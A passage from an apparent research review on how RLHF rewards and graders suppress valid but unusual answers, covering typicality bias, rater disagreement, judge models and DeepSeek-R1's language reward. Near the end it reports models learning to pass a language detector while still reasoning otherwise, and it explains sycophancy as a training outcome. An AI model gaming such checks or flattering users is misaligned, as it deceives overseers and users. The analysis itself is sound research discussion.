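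Concentration does more harm when people want many different answers. In drug discovery, chemists look for a range of promising molecules because most will fail later for reasons that the reward doesn't measure. Sinha and colleagues used inverse probability scaling to train a model that proposes molecules, with a limit of 10,000 evaluations. At the stricter of two quality thresholds, the model found 1,580 distinct molecules, compared with 418 for an established method.

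Losing variety also hurts when the problems change, as the Qwen models' loss of code did on Minerva. A developer who only watches accuracy on the training problems would miss this, and some measures of variety may not show it either. When Lin and colleagues trained a model on its own majority answers, its pass@32 ended 4.9 percentage points below the untrained model's, yet its average uncertainty per token hardly changed. The model had become more certain at the few tokens that decided its answer, but averaging over thousands of routine tokens hid the change.

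## How raters' tastes and disagreements suppress correct answers

In RLHF, two equally correct answers rarely score the same, because raters prefer some correct answers to others. Raters also often disagree, and on hard questions they may be less accurate than the model.

### A taste for familiar text

People tend to prefer text that is familiar and easy to read. Psychologists have found that repeated exposure to something makes people like it more, and that people more readily believe statements they can process easily. *Verbalized Sampling*, a 2025 paper later presented at the machine-learning conference ICML, proposes that raters bring this habit to their comparisons, and calls it typicality bias. It models the reward for answer $y$ to question $x$ as

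$$r(x,y) = r_{\mathrm{true}}(x,y) + \alpha \log \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x) + \epsilon$$

where $r_{\mathrm{true}}$ is the answer's real quality, $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)$ is the probability that the base model gives it, $\alpha$ is the strength of the bias and $\epsilon$ is random noise. The base model's probability is a reasonable measure of familiarity, because the base model has learned to predict an enormous amount of ordinary text.

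Leaving out the noise and putting this reward into the formula for the KL optimum gives

$$\pi^*(y\mid x) \propto \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,\exp\!\left(\frac{r_{\mathrm{true}} + \alpha\log\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}{\beta}\right) = \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)^{\,1+\alpha/\beta}\,\exp\!\left(\frac{r_{\mathrm{true}}}{\beta}\right)$$

The last factor is the same for all answers of equal quality, so training raises each one's base probability to the power $1+\alpha/\beta$ and rescales. The table uses a power of 3, chosen only for illustration.

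| Equally good answer | Base model | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Most familiar | 50% | 78% |
| Less familiar | 30% | 17% |
| Least familiar | 20% | 5% |

The least familiar answer loses three quarters of its probability, although no rater thought it was wrong. Without the bias, all three answers would have kept their original probabilities. Gai and colleagues proposed a bonus for unlikely correct answers. This bonus is the same term as the bias with the opposite sign, so a bonus of the right size would cancel the bias exactly.

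To test whether raters have this bias, *Verbalized Sampling* used HelpSteer, a dataset in which people rated each response separately for correctness and overall helpfulness. From 6,874 pairs of responses that shared a prompt and a correctness rating, it estimated $\alpha$, which measures how much the helpfulness rating rose with the log-probability a base model gave the response. The estimate was 0.57 with the base version of Llama 3.1 405B and 0.65 with that of GLM 4.5, and both results are very unlikely to be due to chance.

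The test used log-probability per token, while the formula applies to the whole answer, so these values can't go directly into the exponent. Suppose, though, that two equally correct answers have the same length, and the base model gives the more familiar one's tokens about 1.65 times the probability of the other's on average, a difference of 0.5 in log-probability per token. With $\alpha = 0.57$, the familiar answer gets 0.285 more reward. If $\beta$ is 0.1 and the reward uses the same scale as the ratings, training multiplies the familiar answer's probability relative to the other's by about 17.

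Equally correct answers can also differ in clarity. Familiar phrasing is often easier to follow, so a rater who calls it more helpful may be right. Some of the measured bias is probably a reasonable preference, so it is hard for a developer to know how much to remove.

### How much variety models lose

Researchers had measured losses of variety well before this explanation appeared. In 2023, Kirk and colleagues found that RLHF made a model's summaries less varied, both among several summaries of one text and across different texts. They found no meaningful difference for instruction following, according to the review of earlier work in *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (Skobelev, Fithian and Han, 2026).

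More recent measurements suggest that larger models lose more variety in post-training. Springer, Advani and colleagues (2026), in *Annotations Mitigate Post-Training Mode Collapse*, compared base and instruction-tuned versions of Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 models with 0.5 billion to 72 billion parameters. Each model wrote many stories beginning "Once upon a time", and a judge model labeled each story's setting, genre, main character's name and five other features. The stories became more varied with model size among the base models, but less varied with size among the instruction-tuned models.

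Springer and colleagues attribute the loss of variety to the fine-tuning examples, which cover a much narrower range than the pretraining text. Larger models copy this narrow range more closely because they fit the examples better. In the researchers' training runs, adding more fine-tuning examples reduced variety further. Nobody compared answers at this stage, so raters' tastes can't be the only cause of the loss.

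Fine-tuning does not always reduce variety. Skobelev and colleagues calculated how often two answers from a model to the same question match, and divided that by how often two people's answers match. On three large social surveys, three of four small instruction-tuned models had typical ratios between 1.6 and 2.9, so their answers were much more uniform than people's. On programming problems the ratios ran from 0.74 to 1.64, so some models wrote more varied programs than people do. Fine-tuning on enough human answers moved the ratios toward 1 from both directions. But the developer needs a large, representative sample of human answers, which nobody has for most questions.

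Springer and colleagues offer a different remedy that starts in pretraining. They put a short description of each document's topic and other features before the document, so that the model also learns to write such descriptions. During fine-tuning, the model sees a description with each example but isn't trained to write it, so the range of descriptions it can write should stay as broad as before. In use, the model first writes a description and then an answer that matches it. On the story test, a 2.5-billion-parameter model trained this way closed about 85% of the gap in variety between the ordinary fine-tuned model and the base model. Developers can't easily add this method to a model that has already finished pretraining.

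### Asking for several answers at once

*Verbalized Sampling* also proposes a remedy that needs no training. In its main example, a user asks a model for a joke about coffee five separate times and gets the same pun about being "mugged" every time. The remedy is to ask once for five jokes with their probabilities. The paper's explanation is that a narrowed model gives the most typical response to any request, and the most typical response to this request is a varied list.

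In creative writing, this method made outputs 1.6 to 2.1 times as varied as asking for one output at a time. It also raised human ratings by 25.7% and recovered about two thirds of the base model's variety. So post-training must have left many of the less familiar answers in the model, and a different prompt could still elicit them.

The probabilities may not add much, though. In *No Single Best Model for Diversity*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) compared the method with a plain request to list every possible answer. They scored each set of 50 answers by the total quality of its distinct answers, as a share of the best possible total. Some questions had a fixed list of right answers, such as the days of the week, and others were open-ended.

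| Prompt | Fixed answers, Llama 8B | Fixed answers, GPT-4o | Open-ended, Llama 8B | Open-ended, GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain request for all answers | 88.6% | 89.8% | 10.0% | 11.0% |
| Same request, with probabilities | 89.8% | 84.3% | 9.2% | 8.7% |
| Original verbalized sampling prompt | 79.2% | 68.6% | 9.1% | 7.3% |

Asking for probabilities helped slightly in one column and hurt in the other three. The gain of 1.6 to 2.1 times is relative to asking for a single answer, so most of it could come from requesting a list. But both models in this comparison are old, and *Verbalized Sampling* found larger benefits for more capable models.

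Liu and colleagues found that average quality fell as a list went on, and that answers in a list were up to 65% shorter than answers given alone. Springer and colleagues found that asking for several stories at once increased variety, but the instruction-tuned models were still less varied than their base models.

### Why raters disagree

When two of three raters reject an answer and the third accepts it, the third may have misread it. Or all three may have understood it but have different standards, as people do for jokes and insults. Or the third may know something the other two don't.

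Developers usually settle such cases by majority vote, which works well against misreading. If raters judge independently and each is right 80% of the time, a majority of three is right 90% of the time. But if only one rater in five knows why a surprising answer is correct, and the others all reject it, a majority of three accepts it just 10% of the time. With eleven raters that falls to about 1%. (The "surprisingly popular" rule, which a later section explains, can sometimes rescue such an answer.)

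Most annotation projects treat every kind of disagreement as misreading. *The Consensus Trap* (Munir, Mah and colleagues, 2026), a review of 346 papers, describes a widespread practice of removing disagreement as noise, by majority vote or by statistical models that assume one true label.

HateXplain, a dataset of about 20,000 social media posts, can be used to check that assumption. Three people labeled each post as hate speech, offensive or normal, and highlighted the words behind their choice. Muhumuza, Ezra and Amiyo (2026), in *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values*, found that raters disagreed on nearly half the posts. In 43% of the disputed posts in the test set, they disagreed only about whether the post was hate speech or offensive.

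Careless reading doesn't seem to explain these disputes, because raters who chose different labels highlighted the same words about as often as raters who agreed. Muhumuza and colleagues divided the number of words that both raters highlighted by the number that at least one did. The average was 0.59 for pairs who chose different labels and 0.57 for pairs who chose the same label, a difference that could easily be chance. Some pairs highlighted exactly the same words and still disagreed.

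This is good evidence against inattention as the main cause, but weaker evidence that the raters had different standards. A rater who doesn't know that a word is a slur, or that a group uses it affectionately about itself, might highlight the same word as a better-informed rater and choose a different label. We therefore can't tell from the highlights whether the two had different standards or different knowledge.

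In *Whose Gold?*, Jha (2026) studied raters whose knowledge probably did differ. In the MultiPref dataset, two crowdworkers and two screened experts compared each of 10,461 pairs of model responses. Jha kept the 2,885 pairs on which the two crowdworkers agreed with each other and the two experts agreed with each other. On 9.2% of these, the experts preferred one response and the crowdworkers preferred the other.

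The dataset has no independent check on who was right, and the two experts disagreed with each other on half of all pairs, so this doesn't mean the crowdworkers were wrong 9.2% of the time. But a developer who hired only crowdworkers would see them agree completely on these responses, with no sign that experts would reverse the decision.

### One score for many raters

A standard reward model has no way to represent two groups of raters who want different things. It gives each answer a single score, and developers usually fit the scores so that

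$$P(y_1 \text{ preferred to } y_2) = \frac{e^{r_1}}{e^{r_1}+e^{r_2}}$$

where $r_1$ and $r_2$ are the two answers' scores. If 60% of raters prefer the first answer, its score is higher by $\log(60/40)$, or about 0.41. That is an accurate record of a fairly even split, but reinforcement learning then exaggerates it. At the KL optimum, the ratio of the two answers' probabilities is its old value times $(60/40)^{1/\beta}$. The table shows how often the model gives the first answer if the two started out equally likely.

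| Raters who prefer the first answer | $\beta = 1$ | $\beta = 0.1$ | $\beta = 0.01$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 51% | 51% | 60% | 98% |
| 55% | 55% | 88% | over 99.9% |
| 60% | 60% | 98% | over 99.9% |

Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024) point out in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* that, with no penalty, the model gives the majority's answer every time, even if only 51% of raters prefer it. They call the near-total loss of the minority's answer "preference collapse".

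A strong penalty can also suppress answers that most raters prefer, because it preserves the reference model's preferences. Suppose there are two possible answers and 70% of raters prefer the unusual one, but the reference model gives it only 1% of the time. With $\beta = 1$, the trained model still gives it only 2.3% of the time.

Xiao and colleagues measured the reference probabilities of random pairs of responses from Llama-2-7B and found that one response usually had nearly all of the pair's probability. They suspect that length is the reason, since each extra word lowers a response's probability. If so, the imbalance doesn't show that the model strongly favors one opinion. A model can express the same opinion in thousands of wordings, and we can't infer much about their combined probability from the probability of one.

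Their remedy replaces the KL penalty with a term that rewards spreading probability over more responses. At the optimum, the model gives each answer as often as the raters' preferences imply. Applying the term to all responses made the small model OPT-1.3B write gibberish, so they limited it to responses that were sufficiently likely under the reference model. Compared with standard RLHF, this version reduced the gap between the trained model's preferences and the reward model's by 29% for Llama-2-7B and 41% for OPT-1.3B.

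Pooling raters' preferences can also put the majority's favorite answer in second place. Skobelev and colleagues cite a result by Siththaranjan and colleagues that a reward fitted to raters with different preferences ranks answers by Borda count, which adds up how often each answer wins its comparisons. Suppose 60% of raters rank three answers A, B, C and the other 40% rank them B, C, A. A wins 60% of its comparisons with each rival. B wins 40% against A and 100% against C, so it averages 70% and ranks first, although A would have ranked first if C had not been included.

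Raters who choose different answers often don't disagree, because they would accept several answers but can choose only one on the form. In *Hidden Consensus*, Chua, Lee and colleagues (2026) asked 20 Malaysians to accept or reject each response separately. One of their examples is the date of Malaysia's independence, which can correctly be given as 1957, when the Federation of Malaya became independent, or 1963, when Malaya joined with Sabah, Sarawak and Singapore to form Malaysia.

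In a study by Chua and colleagues, three participants judged three responses to each of 107 prompts. On 79% of the prompts, a majority accepted each of at least two responses, so a system that keeps only the top response would discard one that most raters accepted. But participants accepted 65% of all responses, and if each rating had independently had a 65% chance of acceptance, about 80% of prompts would still have had two or more responses with majority approval. The 79% therefore shows that the participants were easy to please, and is not evidence of the consensus that Chua and colleagues say standard methods hide. A real reward model also scores every response, so two popular ones would get similar scores. Most of the loss of acceptable responses would come later, when reinforcement learning exaggerates the difference.

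### Values and facts

Evidence from hate speech and politics doesn't carry over directly to factual questions. If a third of raters find a post hateful, a system that reports that share has represented them fairly. But an answer about tax law is right or wrong regardless of how many raters accept it, so their acceptance rate is little evidence of whether it's correct.

Disagreements about taste and disagreements about fact need different remedies. Training a model to match the proportions of raters' preferences makes sense for a question like which drink to suggest. On a factual question, the same training would make the model give a false answer 30% of the time if 30% of raters preferred it. Developers should instead find out whether the minority is right and reward only the correct answer.

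The studies of values show that developers routinely discard dissenting ratings, and the procedure has no step for keeping those that are correct. Because the studies have no independent standard of correctness, they can't show how often a dissenting rater is right about a fact.

### When the grader knows less than the model

As models improve, disagreements between a model and its grader more often come from something the grader missed. In *No Free Labels*, Krumdick, Lovering and colleagues (2025) had finance professionals write 160 questions with full answers, then judge responses from six models. They added 40 corrected math and reasoning questions from an older benchmark. They also had judge models grade the same responses, and measured agreement between the two sets of grades with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 at chance level and 1 when agreement is perfect.

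In one test, GPT-4o answered each question itself and used its answer as a reference for choosing the better of two responses. Kappa was 0.86 on questions GPT-4o had answered correctly and 0.16 on those it had answered wrongly. A judge whose reference answer is wrong is close to guessing, and it will often reject a correct response for contradicting that answer.

Reference answers written by experts recovered much of the lost agreement. With them, the much smaller Qwen 2.5 7B could grade better than GPT-4o could without them. The references have to be right, though. When Krumdick and colleagues used deliberately wrong ones on questions that GPT-4o could answer, agreement fell to 0.21, from 0.46 with no reference. Among the 40 older questions, 15 of the benchmark's original reference answers, which GPT-4 had written, were wrong or had faulty reasoning.

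A good reference answer doesn't guarantee accurate grading either. *Judging Against the Reference* (2026) describes tests in which judge models received references that conflicted with what they had learned in training. Even strong judges often ignored the reference and graded by what they had learned. This could help when the reference is wrong, but it also means that a judge may ignore an expert's surprising answer.

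Judge models can also be too strict about detail. In *Beyond Case Law* (2026), a judge model and human raters graded GPT-4o's answers to questions about legislation, with the official answers available to both. The judge rejected an answer that people accepted in 10.8% of cases, and accepted one that people rejected in 0.9%. It rejected 15% of the answers people considered correct, and 28% of its rejections were mistakes by their standard. Many of the answers it wrongly rejected were accurate but less specific than the official one.

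Human raters can do similar damage when they prefer answers that agree with their mistaken beliefs. Suppose two thirds of raters share a misconception and choose the answer that repeats it, while the rest choose the one that corrects it. The reward model learns odds of two to one against the correction. With $\beta = 0.1$, training multiplies the correction's relative probability by $(1/2)^{10}$, so if the two answers started out equally likely, the correction ends up about a thousand times less likely than the false answer. Researchers use the term "sycophancy" for the resulting habit of telling users what they want to hear.

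The calculation assumes that raters always follow their beliefs, which is surely too pessimistic, since a good correction changes some people's minds. But Munir and colleagues report that annotators who check machine-made labels tend to confirm any plausible suggestion, because disagreeing takes more work. Some low-paid annotators also give the answers they think the client wants, for fear of losing pay. A rater who sees a confident wrong grade next to a correct answer may well let the grade stand.

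### Learning from a weaker teacher

A model can avoid some of its grader's mistakes. Burns and colleagues at OpenAI tested this in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023) by training strong models on labels from much weaker ones, as a stand-in for people supervising models that know more than they do. The strong models usually did better than the weak models that supervised them, probably because a strong model has already learned a good deal about the task in pretraining and the weak labels mainly show it which task to do.

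A student that fits the labels too closely also learns the teacher's errors. To prevent this, Burns and colleagues added a term to the training objective that rewards the student for confidence in its own predictions. In effect, the student trains toward a mixture of the teacher's label and its own best guess. For example, if the teacher gives a true statement a 30% chance of being true and the student's best guess is "true", weighting the two equally gives a target of 65%. The student then learns to accept a statement that its teacher would have rejected. The same term would also reinforce the student's confident mistakes.

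It therefore matters whether the student knows the answer, as *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) emphasizes. *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) gives mathematical limits on how well the student can do, which depend partly on the teacher's accuracy and on how well its confidence matches its accuracy. The paper also warns against training for too long, because the student eventually overfits to the weak labels.

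The method in *Contrastive Weak-to-strong Generalization* (2025) helped more when teacher and student were close in size, for example with 7 billion parameters each, than when a 1.5-billion-parameter model taught a 7-billion-parameter one. This is discouraging, since supervision is hardest to get right when the model is far more capable than its supervisor.

When a weak model labels preferences to train larger models, giving more weight to the labels it is confident about helps a little. In *When Weak LLMs Speak with Confidence, Preference Alignment Gets Stronger* (2026), a 0.5-billion-parameter model learned from 30% of the human preferences in four online question forums, then labeled the rest for larger models. An automatic scorer rated the larger models' answers above a baseline's 56.6% of the time with confidence weighting, 55.8% without it, and 53.9% when the larger models learned directly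 from the human labels. The weak model's labels may have done better than people's because they smooth out individual quirks. But the scorer had also learned from human preferences, so the test measures how well answers match raters' tastes. A model could score higher while losing correct answers that few raters like.

### Keeping dissent and checking it

The simplest way to preserve disagreement is to train on the whole spread of labels. Muhumuza and colleagues compared three small hate speech classifiers. The first was trained on the majority label, and the second on the share of raters who chose each label. The third had a separate output for each of 106 frequent raters and averaged those outputs to make a prediction.

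| Training labels | Accuracy, undisputed posts | Accuracy, disputed posts | Average confidence when wrong on hate/offensive disputes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority label | 80.1% | 57.9% | 71% |
| Share of raters for each label | 80.2% | 57.7% | 65% |
| Separate output for each rater | 82.6% | 54.5% | 50% |

Muhumuza and colleagues conclude that none of these methods solves the problem and that developers need to change how they collect labels, for example by replacing the categories with a scale of harm. But the accuracy score requires a single right label for each post, usually the majority's when raters disagree, so a classifier that faithfully represented the minority would lose points. The fall in confidence is a clearer gain, since a system can send low-confidence posts to a person.

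Averaging the separate outputs also pools the raters again. Muhumuza and colleagues suggest trying jury learning, which lets the developer decide how much weight to give each group of raters. They couldn't test it because HateXplain doesn't record who the raters were. They also cite Fleisig and colleagues, who found that modeling the ratings of the group a statement targets can recover information that majority vote discards.

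For factual questions, it is more useful to ask an expert. In the legal example, a developer who sent every rejected answer to a person would have 38% of all answers checked, and could restore the 28% of rejected answers that people considered correct. Expert reference answers let a cheap judge grade many responses, but each question and answer in the finance benchmark took about an hour to write and verify.

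*Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* reports a proof that when a judge is no more accurate than the model it evaluates, no method of correcting the judge's bias can cut the number of true labels needed by more than half. A developer whose new model is better than every available judge therefore still needs at least half as many expert labels as it would without a judge.

Many projects save money by sending experts only the cases on which ordinary raters disagree. This requires keeping each rater's label, as Jha recommends, and some public datasets no longer have them. This method also misses cases in which the ordinary raters all make the same mistake. Jha found that experts and crowdworkers unanimously chose opposite winners on 9.2% of pairs, and none of those pairs would have been sent to experts. To find such cases, a developer also has to give experts a random sample of the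 unanimous decisions.

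## Unusual reasoning that looks like a fault

A developer can grade only a model's final answer (outcome grading) or also grade the steps that led to it (process grading). Either can penalize a valid method that the grader doesn't recognize.

An outcome grader checks only the final answer, so an unfamiliar method earns the full reward if its answer matches the key. The method loses reward mainly when its answer is in a form that the grader rejects. A process grader has to judge every step, which gives it more chances to reject valid reasoning. Suppose it fails a solution whenever it rejects any step, and wrongly rejects 5% of the valid steps in an unfamiliar method. If these mistakes are independent, a valid ten-step solution passes 60% of the time and a valid twenty-step solution only 36%. However, process grading can catch a right answer that a model reached through flawed steps.

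A judge model's instructions can also put valid but unfamiliar methods at risk of rejection. DeepSeek used a judge model to select some training examples for its reasoning model R1. The judge's prompt, printed in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), defines a correct answer as one that fully matches the reference answer in reasoning and conclusion, and an incorrect answer as one that has major errors or misses the point of the question. A valid solution that uses a different method fits neither definition, but the judge has to choose one of the two labels.

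### DeepSeek-R1 and mixed languages

DeepSeek first trained a model called R1-Zero with one reward for correct answers and another for putting the reasoning and answer in the right tags. It placed no other limits on the reasoning because it suspected that human ways of reasoning would restrict what the model could discover. R1-Zero's accuracy on the 2024 AIME rose from 15.6% to 77.9% during training, but its reasoning was hard to read and sometimes mixed English and Chinese in a single solution.

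When DeepSeek trained R1, it added a reward for keeping to one language:

$$r_{\text{language}} = \frac{\text{number of words in the target language}}{\text{total number of words}}$$

The count covers the chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes before its answer. DeepSeek added this reward directly to the others. If a correct answer earns 1, a correct solution with 80% of its words in English earns 1.8, and a wrong solution entirely in English earns 1.

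But GRPO compares each solution with the rest of its group. Suppose all eight solutions in a group are correct, seven of them entirely in English and one 80% in English. The seven earn 2 each and the eighth earns 1.8. The advantages are +0.38 for each of the seven and −2.65 for the eighth, the same as when the grader rejected the airline upgrade. Dividing by the standard deviation removes the size of the gap, so the update discourages a few Chinese words as strongly as it would a wrong answer. Groups like this become more common as a model improves. The KL penalty did little to prevent such changes, since DeepSeek set $\beta$ to 0.001 and replaced the reference model every 400 steps.

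DeepSeek also filtered its fine-tuning examples. It collected about 600,000 reasoning examples from a partly trained version of R1, keeping only correct solutions and removing any whose reasoning contained mixed languages, long paragraphs or code blocks. A correct solution could therefore drop out because of how the model had written it. (Code was also the method whose loss hurt the Qwen2.5-Math models on Minerva.)

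### Was readability worth the cost?

To measure the effect of the language reward, DeepSeek trained a 7-billion-parameter model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, with and without it. Without the reward, the model mixed languages more and more as training went on. The reward kept language consistency stable, with comparable math performance but worse coding performance. DeepSeek plotted these results and described the coding loss only as "slight". The company kept the reward because it "aligns with human preferences, making it more readable".

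R1 is a documented case of a developer discouraging mixed-language reasoning even though it seems to have helped a little. DeepSeek did this knowingly. It measured how much performance R1 would lose if its reasoning were more readable, and accepted the loss, so it did not mistake the mixed-language reasoning for wrong reasoning.

The comparison doesn't show how much the full-size R1 lost, because that model has 671 billion parameters and may have made better use of two languages. R1 scored 79.8% on the 2024 AIME, slightly above R1-Zero, but the two models' training differed in many other ways.

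Other research gives some reason to think that mixing languages is useful. *The Impact of Language Mixing on Bilingual LLM Reasoning* (2025) traced English-Chinese mixing mainly to RLVR and found that models did significantly better on MATH-500 when free to mix than when restricted to one language. However, a model that has learned to reason in two languages may do badly when suddenly restricted to one. DeepSeek's smaller model could adapt to the restriction during training, so its slight loss is a better estimate of how much the restriction hurts performance.

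*Language Mixing in Reasoning Language Models* (2025) reports that limiting models to Latin or Chinese script improved performance by up to 110%. If performance here means accuracy, a 110% gain is possible only from a starting point below 48%. However, *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Multilingual Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2025) found that forcing models to reason in a particular language often made them less accurate. Which language a model reasons in may therefore matter more than whether it sticks to one.

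The direct link between mixing languages and accuracy looks weak. In *x1* (2026), a study of models that choose which language to think in, responses that mixed languages more than the original model's had a net benefit of 0.85% on one math test, compared with 0.11% for those that mixed less. On another test the figures were 0.26% and 0.21%. The differences are small, and the study did not assign the amount of mixing at random.

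*Brief analysis of DeepSeek R1 and its implications for Generative AI* (2025) raises the alternative of letting the model think in any language and translating the result for the user. A model given this freedom may still answer in the wrong language. In *Hidden Language Consistency Phenomena in Reasoning LLMs* (2026), DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B could reason in any language but had to answer in the one requested. On the hardest tasks, it answered in the requested language less than 90% of the time for six of eight languages. A separate translator could fix the final answer, but if it also translated the reasoning, it might hide a mistake that the reader needed to see.

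On this evidence, it was reasonable for DeepSeek to accept some loss in performance for a model whose reasoning people would read. The case is weaker for a system that only writes programs for an automatic checker, because the loss appeared in coding and nobody may ever read the reasoning.

### How judge models grade proofs

A mathematical proof often has no final answer to compare with a key, so the grader has to judge the steps. *QEDBENCH* (Gonzalez, Amiri Bavandpour and colleagues, 2026) tested how well models do this. Five models wrote proofs for 272 problems from ten areas of university mathematics. Forty-eight experts spent more than 1,000 hours grading the proofs. Seven judge models then graded the same proofs, using scoring guides that the experts had refined. Scores ran from 0 to 1, and a proof needed at least 0.9 to pass.

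The experts passed 67.7% of the proofs. The table compares three of the judges with them.

| Judge | Proofs passed | Share of valid proofs rejected | Share of flawed proofs accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 72.2% | 12.3% | 39.6% |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | 74.1% | about 9% | 38.0% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 90.2% | about 2% | 74.8% |

"Valid" here means that the experts passed the proof. The two approximate figures follow from the others and the experts' pass rate.

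DeepSeek-V3's overall pass rate was the closest to the experts', but it also rejected more valid proofs than any other judge. The valid proofs it rejected partly offset the invalid ones it passed. The experts had passed about 30% of the proofs it rejected, so a developer who took every rejection as evidence of a faulty proof would often be wrong. DeepSeek used a version of the same model to judge R1's training examples, but gave it reference answers to compare with.

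Leniency was still the larger problem. An expert gave one algebra proof 0.5 because a key step assumed what it was supposed to prove. All seven judges missed the error, and several gave full marks. Five judges gave scores between 0.5 and 0.75 to a "proof" that restated the theorem and then broke off mid-word. These scores are too low to count as passes, so the leniency rates in the table don't include them.

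The errors also varied by subject. In complex analysis, DeepSeek-V3 and Grok 4 scored proofs 0.14 and 0.15 lower than the experts did, on average. Gonzalez and colleagues think this is because experts let a proof omit standard steps, while judge models mark it down for omitting them. In combinatorics, Llama 4 Maverick scored proofs 0.36 too high. If a developer used these judges as graders in training, the errors would be systematic. The model would learn to spell out routine steps in one field and could leave gaps in another without being penalized.

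A grading standard can also exclude valid methods on purpose. In a second version of the test, the judges had to penalize proofs that used advanced theorems without deriving them, as a teacher might in an undergraduate course. The judges' scores changed little, with Gemini 3.0 Pro's average falling from 0.957 to 0.926.

QEDBench's rejection rates cover all valid proofs, most of which may be conventional, so they don't measure how judges treat unfamiliar proofs in particular. Gonzalez and colleagues also acknowledge that the experts' grades may exclude valid but non-standard proofs. If an expert and a judge both reject a correct but unusual proof, the benchmark counts that as agreement. A formal proof checker would avoid this problem, but only for proofs written in its own language.

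### A strange move can be brilliant or a bug

In board games, people can check an unusual decision years later with a stronger program. In March 2016, Google DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo played a five-game match against Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players. Its 37th move in the second game was so unusual that some commentators took it for a mistake. DeepMind put the chance of a human playing it at 1 in 10,000, according to a statement reproduced on the website History of Information. AlphaGo won the game, and Google DeepMind quotes Lee on its AlphaGo page as saying that the move convinced him the program was creative.

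Later Go programs, which are stronger than AlphaGo was, reportedly rate move 37 as very good but not quite the best available, and as having little effect on AlphaGo's chances. Their ratings are better evidence of the move's quality than AlphaGo's win, because a player can win a game despite making bad moves. AlphaGo first learned from expert games, then improved by playing against itself, with the result of each game as the reward. A process grader that compared each move with expert play would probably have taught it to avoid move 37.

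Other strange moves in the match were mistakes. AlphaGo lost the fourth game, and Inverse reported that DeepMind's founder, Demis Hassabis, first blamed move 87 and then corrected this to move 79. Hassabis also wrote that AlphaGo had "thought it was doing well", so its own evaluation would not have exposed the error in time.

World chess champion Garry Kasparov apparently made the opposite mistake in 1997, against IBM's computer Deep Blue. Near the end of the first game, in a losing position, Deep Blue made a bizarre rook move and lost one move later. According to Boyd's *Did Kasparov Meet a Superior Intelligence?*, Kasparov spent the evening studying the move and decided that it was a deep trap. But Murray Campbell, one of Deep Blue's developers, told Foo (*Kasparov vs. Deep Blue*, 2014) that a bug had made the computer play a random move instead of the one it had been about to play, which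 would have prolonged the game.

Campbell's account is good evidence, though not everyone accepts it. In the chess forum discussion *Did a bug in Deep Blue lead to Kasparov's defeat?*, the computer-chess programmer Hyatt called the story "idle speculation" and said he would have expected to find it in the book by Campbell's colleague Feng-hsiung Hsu. It is much less clear that the bug cost Kasparov the match. Kasparov's aide told Foo that Kasparov dismissed the idea that the move had affected his later play.

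In the second game, Deep Blue passed up material that Kasparov had expected it to take and played a strong move that shut down his counterplay. Kasparov suspected that a human had helped. *Deep Blue's cheating move* (Silver, 2015) reports that the best chess programs of 2015 chose the same 36th move, so a computer could certainly have found it. Near the end of the game, Deep Blue made a real mistake that would have allowed a draw, but Kasparov resigned without noticing. His aide explained that by then Kasparov was giving the computer the benefit of the doubt.

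Deep Blue's developers had trouble telling good moves from bugs. In the Computer History Museum's *Oral History of Murray Campbell* (2006), Campbell described many cases in which the team disliked a move, assumed it was a bug, investigated and found that every other move was worse. Grandmaster Joel Benjamin sent the team notes on suspicious moves almost every day. Sometimes the fault lay in the search or in the way the computer evaluated positions, and sometimes Benjamin was wrong. Campbell recalled that, as the programs improved, a strange move was "almost always a good move rather than a bug". By then the team had done a great deal of debugging, so this would be a poor rule for a new system. The interview is a rare first-hand account of developers who suspected correct behavior of being a bug and checked before changing it.

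### Reasoning that people can check

Campbell's team could reconstruct the logic of a chess move by analyzing the position. A developer who gets a strange answer from a language model may have little to examine except the model's written reasoning. This is the best argument for legible reasoning, because people can only check reasoning they can follow. Legibility can also protect unusual methods, as it did when Anthropic read the airline transcripts.

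Models can still game a reward for readable reasoning. *Efficient Multilingual Reasoning Transfer via Progressive Code-Switching* (2026) describes models trained to reason in a target language, with an automatic detector checking which language they used. In one method, a stronger judge model also rewarded reasoning that aligned well across languages. The models learned to include enough of the target language to pass the detector while still relying on English and Chinese. DeepSeek's reward would be harder to game this way because it counts every word, but it too measures only the text. Penalizing the content of a model's reasoning can change the visible text without changing the model's behavior.

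## Honest reports that look like malfunction

Instead of answering, a model may report that the task is broken, that it failed to follow an instruction, that the facts have changed, or that something is going on inside it. These reports can be useful, but graders tend to score them badly because each one replaces the expected answer, draws attention to a failure, or makes a claim that the grader can't confirm. When a true report is penalized, the developer loses information. But many such reports are false, and a statement isn't more likely to be true because training discourages it.

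### Problems with no solution

Grading against an answer key can't distinguish a model that correctly says a problem can't be solved from one that has given up. *AbstentionOPSD* (Li and Gu, 2026) uses a problem about a 36-minute payphone call that costs 20 cents a minute after the sixteenth minute. The problem doesn't give the rate for the first sixteen minutes, so the right response is to say that the rate is missing.

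This problem could slip into a training set with an answer key of $8 if its author had a rate of 25 cents in mind. If one attempt in eight happens to assume 25 cents, GRPO rewards the model for making up that number. It makes that attempt more likely and the others less likely, including any that correctly note the missing rate.

Models often miss flaws like this. *Soohak* (Son, Kim and colleagues, 2026) collected new problems from mathematicians and used 99 that reviewers had rejected for contradictions, missing assumptions or the lack of a unique answer as a separate test. A model got credit only if it diagnosed the flaw. Of the eleven models tested, the open model GLM-5 did best, averaging 49.5%, while GPT-5 averaged 43.1%, Claude Opus 4.5 26.6% and Qwen3-235B 2.7%. With three attempts per problem, GLM-5 found the flaw at least once in 73.7% of cases, so it could diagnose many more flaws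 than it reliably did.

Being good at mathematics didn't help models much in finding flaws. Gemini 3 Pro solved 30.4% of the hard problems that had answers and GLM-5 solved only 9.6%, but GLM-5 was better at finding flaws. Larger models and longer reasoning raised scores on the solvable problems but brought no clear improvement on the flawed ones.

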